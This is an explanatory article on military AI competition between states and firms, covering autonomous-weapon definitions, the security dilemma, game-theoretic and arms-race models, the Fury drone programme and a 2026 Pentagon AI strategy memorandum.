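# Competition and Escalation in Military AI: How States and Firms Drive Each Other, and How Critics Explain It

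## Military AI, its makers and the two meanings of escalation

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for intelligence, planning, targeting, cyber operations, logistics or weapons. The competition to build it centres on the United States and China, but Russia, Ukraine, India, Israel, Iran and several European states have joined. Governments adjust their programmes in response to one another's. Private companies, from established arms manufacturers to chatbot developers, supply much of the technology and compete for contracts. Critics fear that the competition will enlarge arsenals and loosen the limits on their use. They also fear that the systems it produces will make confrontations between states harder to control.

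### What armed forces use it for

In the mid-2010s the US military was collecting more drone footage, satellite imagery and intercepted signals than its analysts could make sense of. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan helped create Project Maven in 2017 so that software could process the images. Google worked on it first but withdrew after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analytics company, took the project over in 2019, as The Indian Express' *Mutually automated destruction* (2026) recounts.

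Intelligence is still a main use of military AI, but the range of uses has grown. In a note on the AI company Anthropic, the Congressional Research Service (2026), the research arm of the US Congress, quotes a list of applications that includes simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. For planning, Scale AI promotes what it calls "agentic warfare", in which software agents process incoming data and propose courses of action to a commander. In cyber operations, a model might search an opponent's software for flaws that would let an attacker in. For logistics, the US Army wants autonomous boats to carry supplies by fiscal year 2028, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

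Targeting and weapons are the most disputed uses of military AI. In June 2025 Ukraine sent quadcopter drones against airfields deep inside Russia. Operators chose groups of targets on their screens, and the drones could use computer vision to identify and prioritise targets within those groups, even after losing the radio link. Autonomous weapons predate the current enthusiasm for AI. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that Israel's Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radars without an operator's help in the early 1990s.

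### Software that advises and weapons that select

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a person who decides. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Both may use the same image-recognition software. An officer using a decision-support system approves a particular strike after the software has recommended it, while an officer who launches an autonomous weapon approves a kind of target in a given area before anyone knows exactly what the weapon will hit.

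The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which also calls itself the Department of War) uses a similar definition. Its 2023 directive covers any weapon that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). There are two related categories. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only the targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon can select targets itself while a person watches and can stop it.

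One machine can move between these categories without any change to its hardware. The start-up Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as carrying out the whole mission under human supervision, but in a 2023 interview its chief executive described an operator making the final decision on each attack. According to Just Security, a potentially autonomous weapon then operates as a semi-autonomous one because its users choose to operate it that way.

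US policy leaves room for them to decide otherwise. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) stresses that, contrary to a number of news reports, the policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons. The Pentagon requires human judgment over the use of force, but the Congressional Research Service explains elsewhere that a person can meet this requirement by assessing the surroundings and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself. Even this wording may change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary that he worried a hurried revision could cut testing short.

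The main international forum is the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has spent years trying to define lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). An earlier draft covered systems that can "select and engage" a target. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records that the verb "identify" became one of the most disputed points of a week-long session. The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), uses all three verbs, "identify, select, and engage". Adding "identify" can narrow the definition, because a state could argue that a weapon falls outside it if a person identified the target. The draft partly rules out that argument, because a weapon still counts when a human operator has set the parameters of its targets. The experts adopted a final report, including a characterisation of these weapons,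 by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to their chair's remarks in a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

The delay between a person's decision and a machine's attack matters more for some targets than for others. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers and then returns to ordinary service. It contrasts the bus with tanks, warships and military radars, which are far less likely to have become civilian objects by the time a weapon strikes. Attacks on people are harder still to judge in advance, since a soldier may be wounded or trying to surrender by then.

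### Civilian parts and invisible arsenals

Nearly every component of military AI is dual-use, meaning that it serves both civilian and military purposes. A language model that summarises contracts for a law firm can summarise intercepted messages for an intelligence service with little more than a change of instructions and documents. Graphics processors perform the same arithmetic whether they are training a model on images of cats or tanks. In Ukraine, soldiers turned hobbyists' racing drones into weapons that eventually became more lethal than artillery. The political scientist Denise Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, concludes that private technology companies create most military AI and armed forces then adapt it to their needs.

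Military buyers encourage the use of civilian technology. A Pentagon instruction that took effect in September 2026 tells departments to look for existing, open-source and commercial software before they develop anything new, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Civilian inventions have had large military effects before. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) cites the marine chronometer, a device for commercial navigation that let European navies reach countries once safe from them. The paper argues that general-purpose technologies have often shifted the balance of power more than particular weapons have. It comes from OpenAI, which sells a general-purpose technology, but that does not affect whether the historical examples are accurate.

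Dual use also makes an arsenal difficult to count. Analysts can count missiles in a parade or study satellite photographs of a shipyard, but a trained model is a file. Its owner can copy it onto a thousand drones, or replace it with a better one overnight, without changing how the drones look from outside. A rival that obtained a copy would still be unsure what the model could do because, as Pruet and colleagues note, some models solve problems when given a lot of computing time but fail them when given little. The rival also could not learn the rules of use from the copy, and for the Altius those rules determine which of two legal categories applies.

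Spending figures are a poor guide to a state's military AI because many budgets are secret, and the US total is difficult to track across many separate programmes. Intelligence services therefore watch factory lines, military displays and weapons deals, and infer the rest.

Even combat does not always show what a weapon can do. A 2021 UN report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones that hunted retreating forces in Libya. Some analysts concluded that the drones had acted autonomously, which the manufacturer disputes. If outsiders cannot agree on what a weapon did in battle, they will have more trouble estimating what a rival's weapons could do before they are used.

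### The competitors and what they want

States want military advantage, or at least to avoid a disadvantage, so they seek to find targets sooner, fight where an enemy jams radio links, and field large numbers of cheap machines. Some also want to deter attack. To get industry's help, the United States mostly buys from companies through contracts, whereas China has drawn commercial firms into procurement and joint research under a policy called civil-military fusion.

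Established arms contractors, such as Lockheed Martin, build aircraft, ships and missiles under programmes that can run for decades. They have an interest in keeping those programmes funded and in adding AI to equipment they already sell. The Pentagon's purchasing system developed around such firms and their long timelines, and this slowed Project Maven in its early years.

Defence start-ups want that system to change. Companies like Anduril often develop a product with investors' money before looking for a military customer, so a ten-year purchasing process can ruin them. They gain from contests in which a working machine counts for more than a long record as a supplier. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that the officials in charge of Project Agincourt, a Pentagon effort to speed up the adoption of autonomous systems, have promised to use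 competitions, exercises and performance in combat to decide which systems the department buys in quantity.

Frontier AI companies, the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, do not depend on armies for most of their business. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell to millions of civilian customers. A defence contract brings them revenue and influence over policy, but they can also lose employees and public trust, as Google did over Maven. Some want a say in how military customers use their models, which those customers may not accept. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, and that Anthropic then refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic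 mass surveillance.

### Build-up, crisis and arms race

People who warn that military AI is "escalating" may mean a build-up or crisis escalation. A build-up is growth in the quantity, quality or deployment of military AI. It takes years and can be seen in budgets, factories and new units. In crisis escalation, which may take hours, a confrontation becomes more violent or wider. For example, a patrol boat that had been shadowing another opens fire, or an ally joins the fighting. The Cold War shows that a build-up can go very far without a crisis escalating to all-out war, since the United States and the Soviet Union accumulated tens of thousands of nuclear warheads and never fought each other directly.

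Still, a build-up can make a crisis harder to control. If one country fields software that shortens the time between detecting a threat and answering it, and its rival does the same to keep up, both have less time to check an alarm. Garcia argues that commanders under such pressure may rely on a system's recommendation instead of waiting for a detailed analysis. If the system has failed, or an intruder has tampered with it, the mistake reaches the battlefield sooner. This scenario describes what could happen, not a war that began this way.

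The effect of fighting on the development of military AI is easier to document than the reverse. Armies learn from fighting what works, and then want more of it. Russia's Lancet drone at first depended on human pilots, but during the war in Ukraine it gained features that let it find targets autonomously.

Some makers of military AI argue that a build-up makes war less likely. Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, said in a February 2026 interview that Russia, China and the United States are all building AI weapons as a deterrent, according to The Indian Express. Luckey sells such weapons, but the argument for deterrence is a serious one with a long history in nuclear strategy.

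An arms race is a rapid, mutual build-up in which each rival responds to the other. A state that replaces worn-out equipment on its own schedule is not in an arms race, however much it spends. US officials were responding to a rival when they pressed domestic firms to speed up after China paraded new drones in September 2025.

Commercial rivalry differs from an arms race, although companies also copy each other and hurry. A firm that loses a contract loses income, but its competitor's success does not threaten to kill its staff. Rival firms can also all prosper in a growing market, whereas military advantage is relative, so one side's gain leaves the other less secure even if both have better weapons than before. The two kinds of competition overlap when Anduril and an older contractor bid for the same drone order, because they are commercial rivals and whichever wins strengthens one side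 of a possible arms race.

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on autonomous weapons, rejects the phrase "arms race" for AI as a whole. He argues that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, and nobody speaks of an electricity arms race. This is a good reason not to treat every new chatbot or data centre as a weapon, but it applies less to attack drones and targeting software, which armed forces acquire with particular opponents in mind.

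### Fear, honour and interest

The usual explanations for why states compete in this way are old. Thucydides, the Athenian historian of the war between Athens and Sparta in the fifth century BC, describes a debate at Sparta shortly before the fighting began. Athenian envoys say there that their city acquired its empire, and will not give it up, because of fear, honour and interest. Each of these motives has a counterpart in the argument over military AI.

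One explanation for the competition is that states build military AI because they fear what a rival might do to them. Even if neither government wants conquest, each can see the other's precautions as a threat and respond in kind, a pattern scholars call the security dilemma. If this explanation is right, trustworthy information about the other side's forces and intentions should slow the competition.

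Honour corresponds to the status motive, the wish for rank, prestige or dominance rather than safety. Critics, many of whom write from religious or ethical traditions, call it ego or pride. They hold that leaders want to be first and to be seen to be first. A government with that motive would keep building after the threat had gone, so reassurance alone would not stop it.

Interest appears today mainly as a claim of strategic necessity, that a state must build a capability because it would be intolerable for only a rival to have it. This resembles fear, and officials often conflate the two, but fear can rest on a misreading of the rival, while the argument from necessity rests on what the technology does. If forces with advanced AI can reliably defeat forces without it, even a calm and well-informed government would have to build it. Thucydides' word for interest is broader than the modern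 claim, covering advantage and profit, so it also includes the companies' wish for revenue.

The same statement can fit all three explanations. In 2017 Vladimir Putin declared that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". His remark could express alarm that someone else might rule, an ambition to rule, or a forecast of what the technology will make possible. Telling these motives apart requires looking at conduct, such as whether a state slows down when its rival does, or whether it funds impressive displays at the expense of weapons that work.

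## How fear of a rival leads both sides to build

The security dilemma got its name from an article by John Herz, *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He began with groups that live side by side under no higher authority. Each group worries that another might attack or dominate it, so it gathers power to protect itself. That leaves its neighbours less secure, and they prepare for the worst. Their preparations then give the first group more reason to worry.

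Jervis (1978) explained in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* why good intentions do not break this circle. Householders can bar their windows without alarming anyone but burglars, but states have few such precautions. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same ships could cut off German trade and isolate German colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet, the British saw it as a weapon aimed at them. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring the British nearer to Berlin. Grey was right about this difference, but he overlooked the threat that the British fleet already posed to German trade and colonies.

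Governments often assume that a rival knows their intentions are peaceful. At a 1949 Senate hearing on the treaty that created NATO, Secretary of State Dean Acheson suggested that any nation that felt threatened by it should remember the biblical line about the guilty who flee when nobody pursues them. By that reasoning, a Soviet protest could only be evidence of Soviet guilt. A defence ministry that sees its own targeting software as purely protective can make the same mistake when a rival objects to it.

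The theory assumes that both sides would be content with what they have. Jervis thought British leaders in the 1930s, who blamed the First World War on avoidable misunderstandings, were too ready to treat Hitler's grievances as limited. A government therefore has to judge whether its rival is frightened or greedy, and much of its evidence comes from the rival's weapons.

### Attack, defence and software

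Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether an observer can tell defensive arms from offensive ones.

Attack has the advantage when it is easier to destroy an enemy's army and take its land than to defend one's own. This depends partly on cost. If a state can offset each dollar its rival spends on attack with less than a dollar of defence, a small increase in spending restores its safety. The rival then needs an even smaller increase in reply, and the build-up tapers off. The advantage also depends on how much a state gains by striking first. A state whose missiles could easily be destroyed on the ground is tempted to fire first, whereas a state with missiles in hardened silos can wait.

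When defensive arms look different from offensive ones, a state can protect itself without frightening anyone. A line of forts cannot march into the next country. An aggressor has to buy something else, such as heavy mobile guns, and buying weapons takes time, so its neighbours get a warning. Jervis combined the two variables into four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
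|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm like aggressors, and crises reward whoever strikes first | The dilemma remains, but peaceful states can usually all be fairly secure |
| **Observers can tell them apart** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; peaceful states get a warning | Doubly stable |

Europe before 1914 resembled the doubly dangerous world, mainly because its leaders believed that attack had the advantage. The war showed that trenches and machine guns favored defenders. Jervis argued that if the leaders had understood their own weapons, they would have been in the doubly stable world.

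Jervis was writing about tanks, forts and missiles, so applying his variables to military AI takes some extrapolation. Software clearly makes it harder to tell defensive arms from offensive ones. The same image recognition can steer an interceptor towards a bomber over one's own capital or a drone towards a bomber parked on an enemy airfield. Jervis relied on the time an aggressor needs to acquire offensive weapons, but an overnight update can switch a fleet from defence to attack. Even if a rival inspected every drone and found them all harmless, its findings would apply only to the software version it inspected.

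Rivals can still infer something about a state's intentions from its hardware. No software update can enlarge a quadcopter's battery or move a radar set in concrete, so a state that bought only short-range machines and fixed sensors would be signaling defensive intent. Jervis noted that the United States and Israel would have been more alarmed in the early 1970s if Moscow had supplied Egypt with long-range rather than short-range aircraft. The signal is weaker than it was, though, as Ukraine's quadcopter raid on distant airfields showed.

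It is much less clear whether military AI favours attack. In cyber operations, a model that finds software flaws helps intruders break in and helps owners make repairs. But a secret flaw is useless to an attacker once the owner repairs it, so the attacker has a reason to use it early, and Jervis regarded weapons that depend on surprise as almost always offensive. The Arab-Israeli war of 1973 is a reason for caution about drones. The first analyses of that war concluded that cheap anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles had restored the advantage of the defence, but later studies cast doubt on this, and Jervis declined to give a verdict. Military AI probably belongs in the top row of his table, where offensive and defensive postures are hard to tell apart, but it is too early to say whether attack or defence has the advantage.

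### When restraint pays

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes the dilemma more precise. Suppose two states each decide whether to build a weapon or hold back. The table gives one state's score for each outcome in two games, and the rival's scores mirror these.

| Outcome for the state | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 3 |
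| It builds alone | 4 | 2 |
| Both build | 1 | 1 |
| It restrains alone | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by building, whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, a state scores 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If the rival builds, the state scores 1 by building and 0 by holding back. Both states therefore build and score 1 each, although they would have scored 3 each if both had held back. Promising to hold back does not help, because each side gains by breaking the promise.

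The stag hunt differs in a single number. Its name comes from a story by Rousseau in which hunters can trap a stag if everyone stays at his post, but any of them may run off after a rabbit, which he values less. Let *p* be the probability that the rival restrains. Restraint scores 3*p* on average, and building scores 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so restraint is the better choice when *p* is above one half. Two states that both prefer mutual restraint to every other outcome can still end up building because each doubts that the other will restrain.

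How much trust they need depends on how badly a state suffers if it restrains alone. If it would be at its rival's mercy, with a score of −4 instead of 0, restraint is the better choice only when *p* is above five sixths. Jervis thought that this fear of exploitation drives the security dilemma more than anything else. A claim that the side with slower AI will lose everything therefore raises the level of trust that restraint requires.

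Even in a prisoner's dilemma, both states may hold back if the game is repeated. Suppose each state holds back until it catches the other building, and then builds forever. A state that cheats gains one point per round until its rival notices, and loses two points in every round after that. Let *d* be the weight a state gives to the next round's score compared with this one's. If the rival notices after one round, restraint holds as long as *d* is at least one third. The minimum rises to 0.58 if cheating stays hidden for two rounds, and to 0.80 if it stays hidden for five. An update that nobody can see delays detection, so it makes cheating worthwhile for states that would otherwise have been patient enough to hold back, even though the scores in the table stay the same.

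Much of the dispute about competition in AI is over whether one side does better by building alone than it would if both sides held back. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) treats both the security dilemma and AI development as prisoner's dilemmas, in which building is the better choice whatever others do. It attributes this reading of the security dilemma to Jervis, although Jervis began with the stag hunt, in which each side does best if both hold back, and worked with both games. Its evidence includes the war in Ukraine, where each side went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. That is weak support, because armies already at war have little reason to restrain themselves, whichever game their governments faced in peacetime.

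Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach the opposite conclusion about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. They accept that ASI would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first, premises that might lead the United States to race for it. But they argue that, on these premises, a race is extremely dangerous because it raises the risks of war between great powers, of losing control of the systems and of undermining liberal democracy. A state that puts survival first should therefore prefer joint restraint, so they call the situation a trust dilemma, which has the structure of the stag hunt. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, has sliders for readers to set their own probability of doom, which is useful because two people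 who disagree about that probability may be describing different games.

An analyst can also settle the matter by accident, by leaving out a possible outcome. In 1903 a British army memorandum considered whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the Persian-Afghan border. It compared the outcomes if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and it favored building. Jervis pointed out that it omitted the case in which neither built. Without that case, an analyst cannot tell a prisoner's dilemma from a stag hunt, because the two differ only in whether building alone is better than mutual restraint.

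### How far a build-up goes

These games have only two choices, so they cannot show how much each side will build. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist, wrote a pair of equations for that. If *x* and *y* are the two states' levels of arms, then

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = kx − ay + g

The left-hand side of each equation is the rate at which a state's arms grow. The term with *k* is the state's reaction to its rival's arms, and the term with *a* is how much the cost and weariness of maintaining its own arms slow that growth. The constant *g* stands for grievance or ambition, which would make the state build arms even if its rival had none.

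In this symmetric version the two states end up with equal arms, so *y* can be replaced by *x*, and the growth rate becomes g − (a − k)x. Growth stops when *x* reaches g/(a − k). If *a* and *g* are both 1 and neither state reacts to the other, each settles at a level of 1. With *k* = 0.5 the level is 2, and with *k* = 0.9 it is 10. Once *k* reaches 1, each reaction is at least as strong as the drag, and the build-up has no limit. These differences come only from the states' sensitivity to each other, since their grievances are the same in every case.

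An observer could not tell from the early stages which case applies. If both states start from zero, then after two units of time each has about 1.8 when *k* is 0.9 and 2.0 when *k* is 1. An intelligence service could easily miss that difference, even though only the build-up with *k* at 0.9 will level off.

Richardson's equations also fit Jervis's first variable, whether offence or defence has the advantage. When defence has the advantage, a state can answer its rival's increase with a smaller one, which keeps *k* below *a*. Jervis was not surprised that Richardson's theory fits the years before 1914, when each side's defence budget reacted sharply to increases in the other's.

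Since states cannot see each other's software, they react to estimates of it. Suppose that *k* is 0.5 but each side overestimates the other's arms by 50%. The effective *k* is then 0.75, and the level doubles from 2 to 4. If each side overestimates by a factor of two, the build-up has no limit. Evidence is needed to establish how often governments overestimate in this way. A more basic problem with applying the equations to military AI is that nobody has an agreed unit for measuring *x*.

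### Trading safety for speed

A state can also respond to a rival by taking fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI avoids disaster, so a level of 0.7 means a 30% chance of disaster.

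A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 minus its enmity, *e*. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When *n* teams know nobody's capability, including their own, a team that lowers its safety *s* by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by *µ*. Each extra win is worth *s* times *e*. But the team also raises the risk of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which are one in *n*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = µ/(en). With two teams, and with *µ* and *e* both at 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and half of all races end in disaster.

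The paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster when *µ* is 1:

| Teams and enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both make a disaster more likely in these cases. However, adding teams can lower the risk when *µ* is larger, so that skill counts for more than risk-taking, and teams know only their own capability. Only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team rarely wins against many others.

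Information about the race makes disaster more likely. Suppose that enmity is 1 and everyone knows that the leading team is ahead by 0.1. If the leader chose a safety level above 0.1, its closest rival could overtake it by dropping all precautions. So the leader chooses 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90 percent. The teams would have been more careful if they had not known how close the race was.

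Trustworthy information may therefore not always slow an arms race. If one side learns that its rival has no plans to attack, enmity may fall, which lowers the risk. But the risk may rise if that side learns that the rival's software is almost as good as its own, and inspectors might well reveal both facts at once. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust and merging projects, but they concede that secrecy about capabilities can get in the way of trust.

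For armed forces, testing is the closest equivalent to the model's safety level, and Senator Gallego's worry about a hurried revision of the Pentagon's directive concerns the same trade-off between speed and safety. However, a disaster in the model is equally bad for every team, while the harm from a badly tested weapon may fall unevenly. Such a weapon may kill its owner's soldiers, which gives an army its own reason to test. It may also kill civilians in another country, and a government might give their deaths less weight than it should.

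### When self-interest favours a pause

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that a disaster is never worse for a team than a win by its most hated rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption and concludes that a moratorium on artificial superintelligence can be in a state's own interest.

In the model, two states each choose to race or to pause. Racing makes a state faster, but a winner that raced avoids catastrophe only 85% of the time, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A winner that paused always avoids it. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 minus the winner's advantage, or nothing if the winner takes all. A catastrophe harms both states by an amount *C*, measured against the value of a safe win. The model also includes the leading state's head start and a level of technological uncertainty, which determines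 how reliably a head start leads to a win.

For two equally capable states, with a winner who takes all and uncertainty set at 0.1, a state that races against a pausing rival wins about 82% of the time. The expected scores work out as follows:

| Outcome for the state | C = 1 | C = 5 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races alone | 0.57 | 0.08 | −0.53 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.33 | −1.08 |
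| It pauses alone | 0.06 | −0.43 | −1.04 |

When *C*, the severity of a catastrophe, is 1, the scores form a prisoner's dilemma. When *C* is 5, they form a stag hunt, and pausing is the better choice if the probability that the rival pauses is above about one fifth. When *C* is 10, pausing is the better choice whatever the rival does. The game changes when *C* is about 1.6 and again when it is about 8.9. So people who argue over which game the ASI race resembles may disagree only about how bad a catastrophe would be.

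The boundaries depend on the other assumptions. If uncertainty doubles to 0.2, they fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a sprint is less likely to decide the race. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7 instead, they are about 0.8 and 5.9. When one state has a lead of 0.2 and the cost is between roughly 1.4 and 3.6, the leading state pauses and the other races to overtake it, a case Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. Alarm about catastrophe therefore does not guarantee that both states hold back, and it may give the state that is behind a chance to overtake.

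Other modellers have also found room for cooperation. According to Roussel and colleagues, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon) combines the prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma in a model that allows for returns along the way and different beliefs about costs and timing. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, extends a similar analysis to risks such as misuse and proliferation, and concludes that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

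The moratorium paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Neither fact affects the algebra. The model assumes that when both states pause, one of them still gets ASI safely, so its "moratorium" is closer to a slow, careful race than to a ban. The moratorium scores 0.50 because each state has an even chance of being the one that gets ASI. A state that expected a pause to mean no ASI at all might value the pause differently.

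The paper's claim that a stable moratorium is becoming more likely rests on open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit and the founding of AI safety institutes. These show growing concern, but they are poor evidence of what a government would give up to avoid a catastrophe, and the authors accept that competition still dominates.

The argument applies to only a small part of military AI, because it depends on a catastrophe that strikes both states, whichever one caused it. If a targeting system mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, the people on the bus die, but neither state is in danger. The shared cost *C* is then close to zero, and the model predicts that evenly matched states will race. The argument is stronger for software that helps to warn of a nuclear attack or to control nuclear weapons, because one side's error could destroy both. It might also apply to a cyber weapon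 that spreads beyond its target.

### Divided governments and unfinished races

These models treat a state as a single decision-maker, but ministries, contractors and politicians all have their own aims. Jervis noted that pressure from a military-industrial complex can lead a state to value arms for their own sake. Suppose that contracts or prestige add 1.5 points to the score for building in the stag hunt, whether or not the rival builds. Building alone now scores 3.5 and mutual building 2.5, so building is the better choice whatever the rival does, and the game has become a prisoner's dilemma. Reassurance from the rival would no longer be enough to prevent building, even though the rival has not changed. Roussel and colleagues similarly acknowledge that a US president also plays a short-term game for re-election.

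The models also assume that every player knows the correct scores, but governments in 1914 badly misjudged how much a war would harm them. For ASI, *C* is a guess about something that has never happened. Two governments could unknowingly make different guesses, so that one believes it is in a stag hunt and the other a prisoner's dilemma. The first might then hold back because it wrongly expects the other to do the same.

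Finally, both models of AI races end when somebody wins a single prize, but competition in ordinary military AI has no such end point. One state may lead in drones and trail in cyber operations, and a rival can copy a successful design within months, so falling behind is less often fatal. Jervis observed that a state that can survive being cheated does not have to choose at the same moment as its rival. It can wait to see what the rival does and build afterwards if it must.

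## What states are building in response to one another

### From a Beijing parade to an Ohio factory

If fear of a rival drives the build-up, governments should sometimes hurry to match a weapon that another government has shown off. The best-known possible example began at a military parade in Beijing in September 2025. Xi Jinping, Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong Un watched Chinese forces display several models of drone that could fly themselves into battle alongside fighter jets. *US, China race to build AI weapons*, by the New York Times reporters Frenkel, Mozur and Satarian, describes what happened next in Washington. The Indian Express carried a longer version of their report.

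Three US defence and intelligence officials told reporters the Pentagon had concluded that its programme for unmanned combat drones lagged behind China's. They also thought Russia was ahead in building factories for advanced drones. US officials pressed domestic companies to do more. In March 2026, three months ahead of schedule, Anduril began producing Fury, a self-flying jet that resembled the Chinese models. One defence official called this part of an effort to close the gap with China.

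These officials all spoke anonymously, and people who want money for drones have a reason to say America is behind, but readers can check part of the account against public dates. Fury belongs to the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme, which develops jet-powered drones to accompany crewed fighters, and the case for it is much older than the parade. CSIS's *The Department of Defense’s Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* begins with a September 2021 speech in which the general in charge of US fighter forces said his fleet would not succeed in plausible wars with China over the Taiwan Strait. In April 2024 the Air Force chose Anduril and General Atomics over Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, according to the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*.

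Anduril announced its Ohio factory in January 2025, eight months before the parade, and planned to start production there in July 2026, Air Force Times reported. The company did not name Fury as the factory's first product until January 2026. The parade can therefore explain, at most, why Fury came first and why production began about three months early.

Anduril also had commercial reasons to hurry. When production began on 23 March, it was still competing with General Atomics for a production contract, and the Air Force had not said how many aircraft it would buy. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Look Inside Anduril’s New Factory as Collaborative Combat Aircraft Production Begins* describes a nearly empty hall with 22 workstations, around 30 workers and no robots, where the company hoped to build about 50 aircraft a year. The factory had already cost Anduril nearly $1 billion, according to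 The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A Fury CCA is Now in Production* (2026). A firm that has spent that much before winning an order has a strong reason to show that it can deliver. Both companies won production contracts in June, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics*.

Fury's resemblance to the Chinese drones does not mean that Anduril copied them, either. The Aviationist compares Fury with Australia's Ghost Bat and Turkey's Kizilelma, which also carry their weapons outside the fuselage. Countries with such different enemies probably arrived at similar aircraft largely because of the available technology and the price of crewed jets. The Congressional Research Service's *Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2024) shows that the US Air Force was citing price long before the parade, arguing that its drones would enlarge the fighter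 fleet and protect pilots at a lower cost than current fighters.

So China did motivate the programme, but as the opponent in American war plans since at least 2021. The American plans for these aircraft may also have influenced China's drones, since the United States had published them by 2024 and Chinese designers could read them. The American officials did not say what prompted China's drones, so evidence for that half of the supposed chain of reactions is missing.

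The plans have since grown. In September 2026 the Air Force set a target of at least 500 such aircraft by 2032, according to *Air Force CCA Program Gets Names, Targets 500 Aircraft by 2032* (2026), from the investor news site Primary Ignition. The site cites an estimate by Shephard Media, a trade publisher, that the first 150 could cost around $4.5 billion, or $30 million each. In a July test over the Mojave Desert, a Fury prototype fired a live missile at a simulated target. Anduril's software received the target data, and a person authorised the shot. The Air Force says that a human operator will always keep that authority, so under present policy Fury would fly itself but would not be an autonomous weapon.

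### Hegseth's memorandum

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth sent senior leaders a six-page memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). He ordered every part of the department to become "AI-first" and launched seven projects. Each has one accountable leader, who must show progress every month and hold a first demonstration within six months.

| Project | Purpose |
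|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Elite units and technology firms try out new ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Agent Network | Software agents help to manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes |
| Ender's Foundry | Faster simulation of combat against opponents who use AI |
| Open Arsenal | Technical intelligence becomes a weapon "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Deterrence through changing pressure instead of fixed deployments |
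| GenAI.mil | Commercial AI models for three million military and civilian staff |
| Enterprise Agents | Software agents for office work |

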